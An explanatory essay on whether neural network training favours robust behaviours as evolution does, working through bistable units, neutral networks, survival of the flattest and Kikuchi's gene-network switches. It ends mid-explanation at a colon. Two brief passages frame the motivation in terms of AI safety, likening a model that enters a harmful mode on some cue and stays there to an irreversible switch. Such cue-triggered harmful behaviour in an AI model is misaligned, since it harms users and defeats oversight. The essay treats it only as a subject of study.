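# Does neural network training favour robust behaviours as evolution does? Reversible and irreversible switches as a test

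## What does it mean for a behaviour to be robust or fragile?

A behaviour is robust if it survives changes to the system that produces it, and fragile if small changes destroy it. Biologists study robustness in organisms, which often show no visible effect when one of their genes stops working. Machine learning researchers study it in neural networks, which often give the same answers after someone adds noise to their internal numbers.

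Evolution and neural network training are both long searches. Evolution copies organisms with errors and keeps what works, and training adjusts a network's numbers until its mistakes become rare. Theory and simulation suggest that, among equally good solutions, evolution favours the robust ones. Kikuchi (2024), in *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, found that switches that cannot turn off again were common among high-fitness gene networks sampled at random but rare among evolved ones, because the wiring behind them tended to break under mutation. If training also favours robust solutions, it might keep some unwanted behaviours out of neural networks, provided that those behaviours are fragile.

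### Genotypes and weights

A genotype is the heritable specification of an organism. In the gene-network models used here, it is a table of which gene activates or represses which. The phenotype is the resulting trait or behaviour, and the genotype-phenotype map assigns a phenotype to each genotype. Many genotypes usually share one phenotype, but the number of genotypes per phenotype varies by many orders of magnitude (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020, *From genotypes to organisms*). A mutation is a random change to the genotype. In Kikuchi's simulations, it removes one connection and adds another elsewhere.

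Fitness has two meanings. In population genetics it reflects the number of offspring, so it already includes the effect of anything that helps descendants survive, including robustness. In simulations it is usually a score that the researcher computes from the phenotype. Kikuchi uses the second meaning, so we can ask whether evolution favours some networks over others with the same score.

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through many simple units. The weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly units affect each other (the term here includes biases, which shift a unit's threshold). The loss measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small nudge in each weight, then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

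$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The counterpart of the genotype-phenotype map is what Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the parameter-function map: the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes.

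Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, proposes a direct correspondence between the two kinds of search. With some additions, it looks like this:

| Evolving gene networks | Training neural networks | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Good, though weights vary continuously and the wiring in these models does not |
| Phenotype | The function that the network computes | Good; Vanchurin matches the phenotype to the states of the neurons instead |
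| Genotype-phenotype map | Parameter-function map | Good |
| Fitness | Loss with its sign reversed | Good if fitness is a score, poor if it counts offspring |
| Mutation | A training step, or the noise in it | Analogy only: mutations have no preferred direction and gradient steps do |
| A population with many offspring | Usually nothing, since training updates a single set of weights | No counterpart |
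| Mutational robustness | Parameter robustness | Analogy only, until someone chooses a way to measure distance between weights |

Parts of this are real mathematics. Vanchurin derives the Lande equation, a standard formula for how the average of a trait moves under selection, and reads it as gradient ascent on fitness:

$$\frac{d\bar{x}^i}{dt} = C^{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \bar{x}^j}$$

Here $F$ is the logarithm of fitness and $C$ is how much the population varies in each trait, so selection moves the average faster in directions with more variation. But the derivation approximates fitness as linear near the average. On a plateau where all genotypes are equally fit, the slope is zero and the equation predicts no movement. A preference for robust genotypes among equally fit ones must come from terms this approximation drops, so the equation gives no reason to expect that preference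 in gradient descent.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that training a network by random mutation, with a rule for which mutations to keep, amounts to gradient descent plus random noise in the limit of small mutations. The result is exact, but it covers only one way of mutating networks and does not supply the population that gradient descent lacks. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes a looser parallel, in which gradient descent selects among the random weights that a network starts with. It also notes that living systems can generate new variation locally, whereas a gradient in a new direction affects the entire network.

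The comparison in the last row of the table has a technical problem. Mutational robustness is a share of possible mutations, so measuring it requires only a list of mutations. Possible weight changes can't be listed this way, and how far the weights can move depends on how distance is measured. Many networks use units that pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones. If the weights into such a unit are multiplied by ten and the weights out of it are divided by ten, the network computes exactly the same function, but a change of fixed size now matters ten times less for the incoming weights and ten times more for the outgoing ones. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) mentions this as a reason to define flatness (low sensitivity of the loss to weight changes) with care. Any claim that training favours robust behaviours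 must hold under different measures of distance, or at least be accompanied by the measure used and the reason for choosing it.

### One unit, three behaviours

A single artificial neuron that feeds its output back into itself is enough to show what the switches are. At each time step the unit replaces its output $x$ with

$$x_{\text{new}} = \tanh(w x + I - b)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the feedback, and $b$ acts as a threshold. The external input $I$ is limited here to values between 0 and 1.

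A fixed point is a value of $x$ that the update leaves unchanged, so that $x = \tanh(wx + I - b)$. It is an attractor if the unit returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if small disturbances grow. With weak feedback, the unit has only one fixed point, and its output follows the input smoothly up and down. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, put the boundary for this kind of feedback at a strength of 1. Above that strength the unit can be bistable, meaning that for some inputs it has a low attractor and a high attractor, with an unstable fixed point between them. Which attractor it occupies depends on its earlier states. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it lets the unit store a memory. Living cells get the same effect from positive feedback between genes or proteins, and *Network switches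 and their role in circadian clocks* lists cases from cell-cycle checkpoints to cell differentiation.

Suppose the unit sits in its low state and the input slowly rises. The low attractor and the unstable point move towards each other, merge and disappear, and the unit jumps to the high state. Mathematicians call this merger a saddle-node bifurcation. To find where it happens, rewrite the fixed-point condition as

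$$I - b = \operatorname{artanh}(x) - w x$$

and look for the places where the right-hand side stops rising or falling as $x$ changes. Its slope is $1/(1-x^2) - w$, which is zero at $x = \pm\sqrt{1 - 1/w}$. Putting these two values back in gives the switching points:

$$I = b \pm h(w), \qquad h(w) = \sqrt{w(w-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1 - 1/w}$$

The unit turns on at $b + h$ and off at $b - h$. For $w = 1.5$ the merger happens at $x = \pm 0.577$, and $h = 0.866 - 0.658 = 0.208$. For $w = 2$ it happens at $x = \pm 0.707$, and $h = 1.414 - 0.881 = 0.533$. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) charts every setting of an equivalent unit, and its formulas give the same numbers after a change of variables (its weights are four times as large).

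The unit's behaviour now depends on whether these two points fall inside the allowed range of inputs. Kikuchi sorts gene networks by a test that also works here. We start the unit low at zero input, raise the input slowly to 1, lower it again, and compare the two traces. If they coincide, the response counts as monostable. With $w = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, the unit turns on at 0.708 and off at 0.292, so it is a toggle switch. With $b$ lowered to 0, the unit turns on at 0.208 but would need an input of −0.208 to turn off, which is outside the allowed range, so it is a one-way switch.

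| Feedback $w$ | Half-gap $h$ | Toggle switch when $b$ is between | One-way switch when $b$ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | never | never |
| 1.25 | 0.078 | 0.078 and 0.922 | −0.078 and 0.078 |
| 1.5 | 0.208 | 0.208 and 0.792 | −0.208 and 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.533 | never | −0.533 and 0.467 |

At $w = 2$ the two switching points are 1.066 apart, which is wider than the input range, so a toggle is impossible. The upper limit for the one-way switch drops to 0.467 because above that value even full input doesn't turn the unit on.

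The test can record a monostable response even when the unit has two attractors. With $w = 1.5$ and $b = 0.9$, the unit has two attractors for inputs above 0.692, but moving from the low one to the high one would take an input of 1.108, so the sweep never reaches the second attractor. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by counting only reachable attractors, meaning those that some relevant input sequence can lead to.

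### Distance to the border

If we plot $w$ against $b$, each behaviour occupies a region of the plane. The toggle region is widest just above $w = 1$ and narrows to a point at about $w = 1.95$, $b = 0.5$. The one-way region has zero width at $w = 1$ and widens until it spans one unit of $b$. A mutation or a training step moves the network to a new point, and the behaviour survives if that point is in the same region. We can therefore measure a network's fragility by its distance to the nearest border, relative to the size of the changes it is likely to undergo.

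For example, the toggle at $w = 1.5$, $b = 0.5$ survives any shift in $b$ smaller than 0.292. The one-way switch at $w = 1.5$, $b = 0$ survives shifts only up to 0.208, or about 0.18 if $w$ falls at the same time. If $b$ jumps by 0.25 in either direction, the toggle always survives and the one-way switch never does. If the jump is 0.1, both always survive, so they are equally robust to jumps of that size.

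At $w = 2$ the order reverses. A one-way switch with $b$ near −0.03 tolerates shifts of up to 0.5, and no toggles remain for comparison. So irreversibility does not by itself make a switch fragile. Fragility depends on how the network implements the switch, and a network of many genes can implement one in ways that a single unit cannot.

More realistic models also have borders like these. *Tunable ultrasensitivity*, a study of switch-like responses in cells, describes the same mechanism, in which strong positive feedback pushes the switch-off point below zero and makes the switch irreversible. In a cell-cycle model from *Inverse bifurcation analysis*, this happens when one feedback strength rises from 0.9 to 1.099. In a model of tissue growth from *Control of tissue homeostasis, tumorigenesis, and degeneration by coupled bidirectional bistable switches*, a 15% cut in one parameter makes the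 tumour state permanent. In the cell-cycle and tissue models, a modest change replaces reversible behaviour with irreversible behaviour, which is the opposite of what one might guess from the gene-network result.

Dayarian, Chaves and colleagues (2009), in *Shape, Size, and Robustness*, apply the same picture to the genes that form the segments of a fruit fly embryo. They call the set of parameter values that maintain the correct pattern the feasible region, treat a series of small mutations as a random walk inside it, and measure robustness by how long the walk takes to leave. The walk tends to leave in the directions where the region is narrow, so the pattern can be fragile even if the region has a large volume.

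### Changed wiring, disturbed activity, changed input

The changes so far have been to weights, but robustness can also be defined for genotypes. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of single-mutation neighbours with the same phenotype. The robustness of a phenotype is then the average over all genotypes that produce it. This average can hide variation, since one behaviour may have both robust and fragile versions. Kikuchi uses a related measure, cutting each of a network's 120 connections in turn and counting those whose loss pushes fitness below 0.5. These connections are the essential edges, and a network with few of them is mutationally robust.

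State robustness is a running system's ability to return to its earlier activity after a disturbance, with its weights unchanged. At $w = 1.5$, $b = 0$ and zero input, the unit has attractors at about 0.86 and −0.86 and an unstable point at 0, so the high state recovers from any disturbance smaller than 0.86. At $b = 0.2$, close to the border of the one-way patch, a downward disturbance of about 0.15 is enough to switch the unit off.

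A behaviour can also be robust to changes in input. The toggle at $b = 0.5$, for example, does not switch when its input wobbles between 0.3 and 0.7. In machine learning, the concern is more often a lasting shift in the kind of data a model receives. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) defines robustness to such shifts alongside robustness to weight changes. In both definitions, the loss must stay the same for every change up to a given size, whether to the data distribution or to the weights. In the single unit, the two kinds of robustness partly coincide because input and threshold enter only as $I - b$. Raising every input by 0.1 therefore has exactly the same effect as lowering $b$ by 0.1, but changes to $w$ have no equivalent change in input.

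These kinds of robustness often seem to occur together. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010) found that yeast genes which protect against environmental or random disturbances also protect against mutations, and about equally well. *Evolution of Robustness to Noise and Mutation in Gene Expression Dynamics* (Kaneko, 2007) studied the link by evolving simulated gene networks with noisy activity. It compared how much fitness varied between repeated runs of the same genotype with how much average fitness varied between genotypes. With enough noise, the variation between genotypes stayed smaller. *A Reexamination of Noise-Driven Robustness Evolution in Gene Regulatory Networks* (Amemiya and Sakata, 2026) rebuilt the simulation and reproduced the main pattern. However, variation between genotypes also depends on how diverse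 the population is, so a population of near-copies would show little of it even if every member were fragile.

But a system can also be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another. In *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks*, bistable gene networks resisted both input noise and internal noise, although the fitness score did not reward this. Yet in Kikuchi's random sample, the bistable networks had more essential edges. The single unit can also hold its memory robustly while its ability to switch on is fragile. At $w = 2.5$ and $b = 0.09$, it is a one-way switch whose high state, at zero input, recovers from disturbances of up to about 0.92, but if $b$ rises by only 0.006, full input no longer turns it on.

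### Two meanings of "basin"

The word "basin" makes these easy to confuse. In dynamics, a basin of attraction is a set of states: all the starting values of $x$ from which the running system settles into a given attractor, with the weights held fixed. In deep learning, a basin is usually a region of weights throughout which the loss stays low. The unit in the last example has a wide basin around its high state and sits at the very edge of the region of weights where it works. (Evolutionary biologists add a third use, for the genotypes from which uphill steps can reach a given fitness peak.)

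Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use "robust" to mean robust to changes in a model's weights. When they moved the weights of language models in random directions, benchmark scores hardly changed up to some distance and then collapsed. In the most damaging direction they could find, a very short move ruined the model. The worst direction is only slightly worse than a typical one in the two-parameter example above (0.18 against 0.208), but the gap is very large with billions of parameters. "Robust to weight changes" therefore means little unless we know whether the changes are random or chosen to do harm. The collapse is abrupt when the score counts right and wrong answers, but measures based on the probabilities that a model gives to its answers change smoothly.

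Training moves through the space of weights, so if it has a bias like evolution's, that bias should favour behaviours that are robust to weight changes. Experiments on trained networks can settle whether training's search has this bias. Whether such a bias would keep out hazardous behaviours also depends on where those behaviours lie in weight space. A model that enters a harmful mode on some cue and never leaves it would be a kind of one-way switch, and at $w = 2$ all switches are one-way.

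## Why does evolution favour genotypes that survive mutation?

The ability to survive mutations benefits an organism mainly through its offspring, because a robust parent's mutated offspring are more likely to be viable. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives a simple example. Two strains copy themselves equally fast, and half of all offspring carry a mutation. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, compared with one in five in strain B, and the rest are lethal. Strain A therefore has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% viable offspring, and strain B has 60%. If descendants inherit these percentages, strain B grows about 1.1 times as fast and eventually takes over.

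This is second-order selection, which favours the more robust genotypes among those that are otherwise equally fit. It requires heritable differences in robustness and enough mutations for those differences to matter.

### Neutral networks

A neutral network is a set of genotypes that have the same high fitness and are connected to one another through single mutations. The idea goes back to a puzzle about proteins that Salisbury raised in 1969, as Manrubia and colleagues recount. He pointed out that there are vastly more possible proteins than have ever existed on Earth, and concluded that mutation had almost no chance of finding one that works. Maynard Smith replied in 1970 that evolution doesn't have to search the whole space. If a working protein has at least one working neighbour, a protein one mutation away, mutations can lead from one to the next without passing through broken ones.

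Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, looked for such networks among simulated gene circuits. A circuit counted as working if it led from a given starting pattern of gene activity to a given stable pattern. With 20 genes, fewer than one random wiring in 100 million worked, but the working ones were not isolated. For circuits of five genes, the researchers could list all 37,338 working wirings out of 63 million. A random walk that changed one connection at a time and passed only through working wirings reached every one.

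The robustness of working 20-gene circuits, measured as the share of single changes that left the function intact, ranged from 0.3% to 98%. So second-order selection has plenty of variation to act on, and a fragile circuit can evolve into a robust one without losing its function along the way.

### Where a population settles

In 1999 van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how a population spreads over a neutral network. All genotypes on the network have the same fitness, and all others have much lower fitness. Each offspring has one mutation with probability $U$, drawn evenly from the $n$ possible ones. Let $P_s$ be the share of the surviving population that has genotype $s$. In equilibrium, unmutated copies of $s$ and mutants from its neutral neighbours must together replace that share:

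$$P_s = g\left[(1-U)\,P_s + \frac{U}{n}\sum_{t \sim s} P_t\right]$$

The sum runs over the neutral neighbours of $s$, and $g$ is the factor by which reproduction makes up for the offspring that fell off the network. Adding this equation up over all genotypes gives $1/g = 1 - U + U\bar d/n$, where $\bar d$ is the population's mean number of neutral neighbours. If we put that back in, the mutation rate cancels:

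$$\bar d\, P_s = \sum_{t \sim s} P_t$$

This is an eigenvalue equation for the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. Since all the shares are positive, $\bar d$ must be the largest eigenvalue. The mutation rate affects how quickly the population reaches its final distribution, but that distribution depends only on the structure of the network.

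The simplest example is a path of three genotypes, A–B–C. Each end has one neutral neighbour and the middle has two, so a population spread evenly over the path has 4/3 ≈ 1.33 neutral neighbours on average. Under selection and mutation, the equation gives $\bar d P_A = P_B$ and $\bar d P_B = P_A + P_C$. With $P_A = P_C$, this means $\bar d^2 = 2$, so the average rises to $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The middle genotype then has 41% of the population and each end has 29%, because the middle receives mutants from both sides and loses fewer of its own.

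The derivation assumes an infinite population. If the population size $N$ is so small that $NU$ is far below 1, nearly everyone has the same genotype at any given time. An occasional mutant appears, which dies out if it is harmful and has a $1/N$ chance of taking over if it is neutral. The population then moves like a single walker that tries a random mutation, accepts it if it is neutral and otherwise stays put. Such a walker spends equal time on every genotype, because robust genotypes are easier both to enter and to leave, so its average on the path is again 1.33.

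But van Nimwegen and his colleagues also describe a walker that chooses only among neutral neighbours, so it moves at every step. It spends time at each genotype in proportion to that genotype's number of neutral neighbours. On the path, this means 25%, 50% and 25% of its time, and an average of 1.5 neutral neighbours, which is higher than the infinite population's average. So a lone searcher can also be biased toward robustness, depending on what happens when it tries a harmful step.

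To test the theory, they simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters that had to fold into a particular shape. The neutral network had 51,028 sequences. Of the 54 possible mutations to a sequence, between 1 and 24 were neutral, with an average of 12.0. The largest eigenvalue was about 15.7. In populations of 10,000, the average number of neutral neighbours converged to that value whether the population started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or 24. The population average stayed near 12.0 when $NU$ was below 1, and reached 15.7 only when $NU$ was above about 500.

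That is 31% more neutral neighbours than under even sampling. But the neutral share of all mutations rose only from 22% to 29%, so most mutations still broke the molecule. Second-order selection can only move a population to the most connected part of the existing network, and even the best sequence for this shape tolerated fewer than half of its mutations.

*Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) extends the result to proteins, again provided the population is large enough. *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) adds recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, and finds that it also concentrates populations in highly connected regions.

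### When a flatter peak beats a higher one

So far all the competitors copied themselves at the same speed. If mutations are frequent enough, robustness can also make up for slower copying. Suppose each offspring carries $U$ new mutations on average, in Poisson-distributed numbers, and each mutation is harmless with probability $v$ and lethal otherwise. The chance that an offspring has no lethal mutation is then $e^{-U(1-v)}$, so a type that copies itself at speed $w$ has the growth rate

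$$w\,e^{-U(1-v)}$$

Compare a fast, fragile type with $w = 1.0$ and $v = 0.2$ to a slower, robust type with $w = 0.9$ and $v = 0.8$. At $U = 0.05$ the fast type is ahead, at 0.96 against 0.89. At $U = 1$ it is far behind, at 0.45 against 0.74. The two growth rates are equal at

$$U^* = \frac{\ln(w_1/w_2)}{v_2 - v_1} = \frac{\ln(1/0.9)}{0.6} \approx 0.18$$

and above that mutation rate the robust type wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the winner sits on a lower but broader fitness peak.

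If $w_1 = w_2$, the critical mutation rate is zero, so the more robust type has the advantage at any mutation rate. The advantage is only about $U(v_2 - v_1)$ per generation, and chance outweighs it unless it is larger than roughly $1/N$. This is why the condition involves the product $NU$. In the RNA example, sequences typically differ from the average by 3.4 neutral neighbours out of 54, or about 6% of mutations. By this rough estimate, $NU$ has to be about 16 before such a difference outweighs chance, which fits the gradual rise between $NU = 1$ and $NU = 500$.

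Wilke and Adami also describe an experiment with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for limited resources. Researchers evolved each of 40 strains for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. The strains evolved at the low rate tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers then chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed and had the two strains in each pair compete. The faster strain was at least 50% faster in all 12 pairs and more than ten times faster in two. The faster strain won every competition at low mutation rates and lost every one at high rates.

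The experiment shows that robustness can outweigh even a large difference in speed, but not how often evolution trades speed for robustness, because the 12 pairs were the extreme ones. Both strains were present from the start, so the result doesn't depend on which was easier for evolution to find.

The evidence from living things was weaker. In 2003 Wilke and Adami knew of no clear demonstration in viruses, although some viruses have about one mutation per genome per generation. In the most cited experiment, a virus strain took over when it started as a tenth of the population but not when it started as a thousandth. This could be due to chance, or to the strain's fitness depending on how common it is.

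The name "survival of the flattest" can also mislead. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is a component of fitness, like copying speed, so the flattest type is the fittest at high mutation rates. This is correct if fitness means the number of surviving descendants. Where fitness is a computed score, as in Kikuchi's simulations, second-order selection appears as a bias among networks with equal scores.

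### Noise as a second route to robustness

Second-order selection acts through mutated offspring, so it is weak when mutations are rare. Noise in gene activity, however, affects every individual. If noise easily knocks a network out of the right state, the network fails within the individual's lifetime and ordinary selection removes it. If the wirings that tolerate noise also tend to tolerate mutations, mutational robustness will evolve as a by-product, even where $NU$ is too small for second-order selection to have much effect.

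Kaneko's simulations from 2007 explore this route. In the version that Amemiya and Sakata rebuilt, a network has 64 genes, and each connection $J_{ij}$ is −1, 0 or +1. The activity of gene $i$ follows

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \tanh\Big(\beta \sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big) + \sigma\,\eta_i(t)$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply genes respond, $\eta_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its strength. Eight of the genes are outputs, which do not feed back into the network, and fitness is highest if all eight stay on. In each generation the program runs each of 300 networks 300 times, keeps the quarter with the best average fitness, and makes four copies of each with one changed connection.

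With very little noise ($\sigma = 0.005$), networks with perfect fitness appeared quickly, but poor ones kept appearing throughout the 200 generations. Once $\sigma$ passed about 0.1 to 0.2, perfect networks took longer to appear, but almost the entire population then scored close to the maximum. Fitness fell again when $\sigma$ reached 0.9 or more. The best network from the run at $\sigma = 0.005$ reached a target state from only 24% of random starting states, while the best from the run at $\sigma = 0.1$ did so from nearly all.

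In the reproduction, the threshold lies at a higher noise level than in the original, and the two signs of robustness (small differences in fitness between genotypes and wide basins of attraction) appear at noise levels further apart than Kaneko reported. Amemiya and Sakata suspect that details of the simulation, such as how mutations work, cause these differences.

The low-noise runs also bear on second-order selection. With 300 networks and one mutation per offspring, $NU$ was 300, which would have been enough for most of the effect in the RNA simulations. But 200 generations of second-order selection increased mutational robustness much less than moderate noise did. If gene networks resemble this model, noise may be the more important source of mutational robustness.

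All this depends on the same wirings being robust to both noise and mutation. Evolved networks can't show whether this is true in general, because evolution might have produced the correlation. Ciliberti and colleagues sampled working circuits without evolving them and still found a correlation of about 0.7 between tolerance to mutation and tolerance to a changed starting state. *Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map illuminates a trade-off* (Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama, 2026) used a model small enough to check every genotype. The model has six genes and 15 connections, each +1 or −1, which makes 32,768 genotypes. Those that reliably produced one pattern of activity despite noise lay deep inside the region of high fitness, where most mutations did no harm, while the unreliable ones lay near its edge.

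But a mutation near the edge can also produce a pattern that suits a different environment. In Ikeda and colleagues' simulations, stronger noise in a fixed environment favoured robust genotypes, while frequent changes of environment favoured less robust ones. So whether evolution favours robustness also depends on how long the goal stays the same.

### Common behaviours arrive first

Evolution can favour a behaviour for a reason that has nothing to do with surviving mutation: mutations may simply produce it more often. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied how long a population takes to find a new phenotype. Let $\varphi$ be the average chance that a mutation turns the current phenotype into the new one. A population of $N$ then produces about $NU\varphi$ individuals with the new phenotype per generation, and the median waiting time is

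$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{NU\varphi}$$

when the population is diverse. (In a uniform population a different factor replaces $N$, but the waiting time is still proportional to $1/\varphi$.) To a first approximation, $\varphi$ equals the new phenotype's volume, its share of all genotypes. A phenotype with a thousandth of the volume therefore takes about a thousand times as long to appear.

These differences were very large for RNA molecules of 20 letters, which can fold into 11,219 shapes. Simulated populations that started from one common shape found the most frequent alternatives within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they still had not found 42% of the shapes that were one mutation away from some sequence with the starting shape. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take more than $10^{13}$ generations.

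They then compared two shapes that were both fitter than the starting one. Mutations produced the first shape about 45 times as often as the second. The first was much more likely to take over, even when the second was fitter, because the first had usually spread before the second could. At high mutation rates the second shape appeared regularly, but it was less robust and lost more of its offspring to mutation. The second shape was therefore held back both by how rarely mutations produced it, which matters before a phenotype has appeared, and by its lower robustness, which matters afterwards.

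Common phenotypes are often simple. In 2022 Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explained this with a result from information theory. A simple structure takes fewer instructions to specify, which leaves more of the genotype free to vary. For a broad class of maps, the probability that a random genotype produces phenotype $p$ obeys

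$$P(p) \le 2^{-aK(p) - b}$$

where $K(p)$ measures complexity, roughly as the length of the shortest description of $p$. The values of $a$ and $b$ differ from map to map, but within one map they are the same for every phenotype. If $a = 1$, ten extra bits of description lower the ceiling about a thousandfold. Since it is only a ceiling, a simple phenotype can still be rare, but a complex one can't be common.

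One test of this used a model in which square tiles stick together to form larger shapes, much as proteins assemble into complexes. All of the about 13 million possible shapes made of 16 tiles had the same fitness. Only 17 have the full symmetry of a square or its fourfold rotational symmetry, yet these made up about 30% of the shapes that evolved. In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 randomly chosen parameters, the behaviour of real yeast was among the simplest and also the most likely to arise. Randomly chosen neural network weights show a similar bias toward simple functions.

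### Volume without robustness

Phenotypes with a large volume are usually robust as well. A toy model in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* shows why. Suppose genotypes have $L$ binary letters, and a phenotype requires particular values at $\ell$ of them and ignores the rest. Its volume is $f = 2^{-\ell}$, and its robustness is the share of letters that can change freely:

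$$r = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L} = 1 + \frac{\log_2 f}{L}$$

A phenotype that fixes 5 of 20 letters has a volume of 1/32 and a robustness of 75%. One that fixes 10 has a volume of 1/1,024 and a robustness of 50%. Robustness therefore rises with the logarithm of volume, so a large difference in volume may come with only a modest difference in robustness. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness*, found roughly this pattern in models of RNA folding, protein folding and protein assembly. They compared each model with a version that had the same volumes but assigned genotypes to phenotypes at random. In the random version, robustness equals volume, which would be 3% and 0.1% for the two phenotypes above.

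Because of this correlation, we can't tell which bias produced most evolutionary outcomes. If a common, robust phenotype wins, it may have won because mutations produced it first or because its offspring survived. For example, the symmetric tile shapes evolved about as often as they would appear in a random sample of genotypes. This suggests that arrival explains most of the result, but Johnston and colleagues note that simple phenotypes are also more robust.

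But phenotypes with the same volume can differ greatly in robustness. Among the 20-letter genotypes, the phenotype "the number of ones is even" covers half of all genotypes, but any single mutation destroys it, so its robustness is zero. The phenotype "the first letter is a one" also covers half of all genotypes and has a robustness of 95%. *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* (Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues, 2023) derives the highest robustness that a given volume allows, though a phenotype's actual robustness may be far below it.

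Suppose two equally fit phenotypes share the 20-letter space and every other genotype is lethal. The fragile phenotype consists of 1,000 separate pairs of neighbouring genotypes, so each of its 2,000 genotypes tolerates one of its 20 possible mutations. The robust phenotype consists of eight genotypes, in which three letters vary freely, so each tolerates three of its 20 possible mutations. Fragile genotypes make up 99.6% of the working ones, so a search that stops at the first working genotype would nearly always stop at a fragile one. Suppose instead that a large population starts evenly spread over all 2,008 genotypes, and one offspring in ten carries a mutation. The ratio of robust to fragile individuals then grows by about 1.1% per generation. The robust phenotype makes up half the population after about 500 generations and eventually takes over almost completely.

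A phenotype that is common but fragile can therefore distinguish the two biases. It should be common among evolved genotypes if arrival determines the outcome, and rare if second-order selection does. The comparison needs a reference ensemble, a sample drawn evenly from all genotypes of the same fitness, because a phenotype could be rare among evolved genotypes only because it is rare among all genotypes of that fitness.

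Changing the mutation rate gives a further check. A higher rate makes both phenotypes appear sooner by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative rates of arrival, but it increases the advantage of the robust one. A researcher can also remove arrival from the comparison by starting with both phenotypes already in the population, as in the digital-organism competitions.

Kikuchi's one-way switches can separate the biases because they are common in the reference ensemble, usually fragile, and rare among the evolved networks.

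## Why do evolved gene networks rarely contain fragile one-way switches?

In Kikuchi's simulations, one-way switches were rare among evolved networks because nearly every mutation broke the most fragile ones. The few that evolved were wired differently and could often keep working after losing any single connection.

### The model

Each network has 40 genes and 120 connections, or edges, so an average gene receives three. One gene receives an external input $I$ between 0 and 1, and another produces the output. An edge from gene $j$ to gene $i$ either activates its target ($J_{ij} = 1$) or represses it ($J_{ij} = -1$), with nothing in between. At each time step, every gene takes a new activity level between 0 and 1:

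$$x_i(t+1) = R\Big(I\,\delta_{i,0} + \sum_j J_{ij}\,x_j(t)\Big), \qquad R(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(y-0.424)}}$$

The symbol $\delta_{i,0}$ is 1 for the input gene and 0 for all others. A gene that receives no signals has an activity of $R(0) = 0.3$.

$R$ is an S-shaped curve like tanh, but its slope never exceeds 0.5. A gene that activates itself therefore has a feedback strength of at most 0.5, half of what the single unit described earlier needed to become bistable. In this model, a switch requires several genes that reinforce one another.

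To compute the fitness, the program sets all genes to 0.3, runs the network without input until it settles, and records the output. It then raises the input to 1 without resetting the genes, lets the network settle again, and takes the difference:

$$f = \max\left[x_{\text{out}}(1) - x_{\text{out}}(0),\; 0\right]$$

A network whose output rises from 0.04 to 0.95 has a fitness of 0.91. The score doesn't depend on whether the output falls again when the input goes away, so a one-way switch can score as highly as a toggle.

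A separate test then sorts the networks by behaviour, using the same input sweep that was used for the single unit. The program changes the input in steps of 0.005, lets the network settle after each step, and ignores differences of up to a millionth between the upward and downward traces. Networks whose traces differ at zero input count as one-way switches, and those whose traces differ only at intermediate inputs count as toggles.

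### How to sample networks without evolving them

A reference ensemble has to sample all networks of a given fitness evenly, and highly fit networks are too rare to find by drawing at random. *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* (Kaneko and Kikuchi, 2022) uses a slightly smaller model with 32 genes and 80 edges. It has about $10^{145}$ possible wirings, and about one in $10^{16}$ reaches a fitness of 0.99. About $10^{129}$ wirings are therefore that fit, but a computer testing a million random wirings per second would need about 300 years to find one.

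Both studies solve this with multicanonical sampling, a method from physics. Berg and Neuhaus, in *Multicanonical Potts Model Simulation*, used it for materials that change abruptly between two phases, where ordinary simulations get stuck in one phase. On a grid of 50 by 50 sites, an ordinary simulation needed about 270,000 sweeps to cross to the other phase and back, and theirs needed about 24,000. For gene networks, fitness takes the place of energy, and the method works like this:

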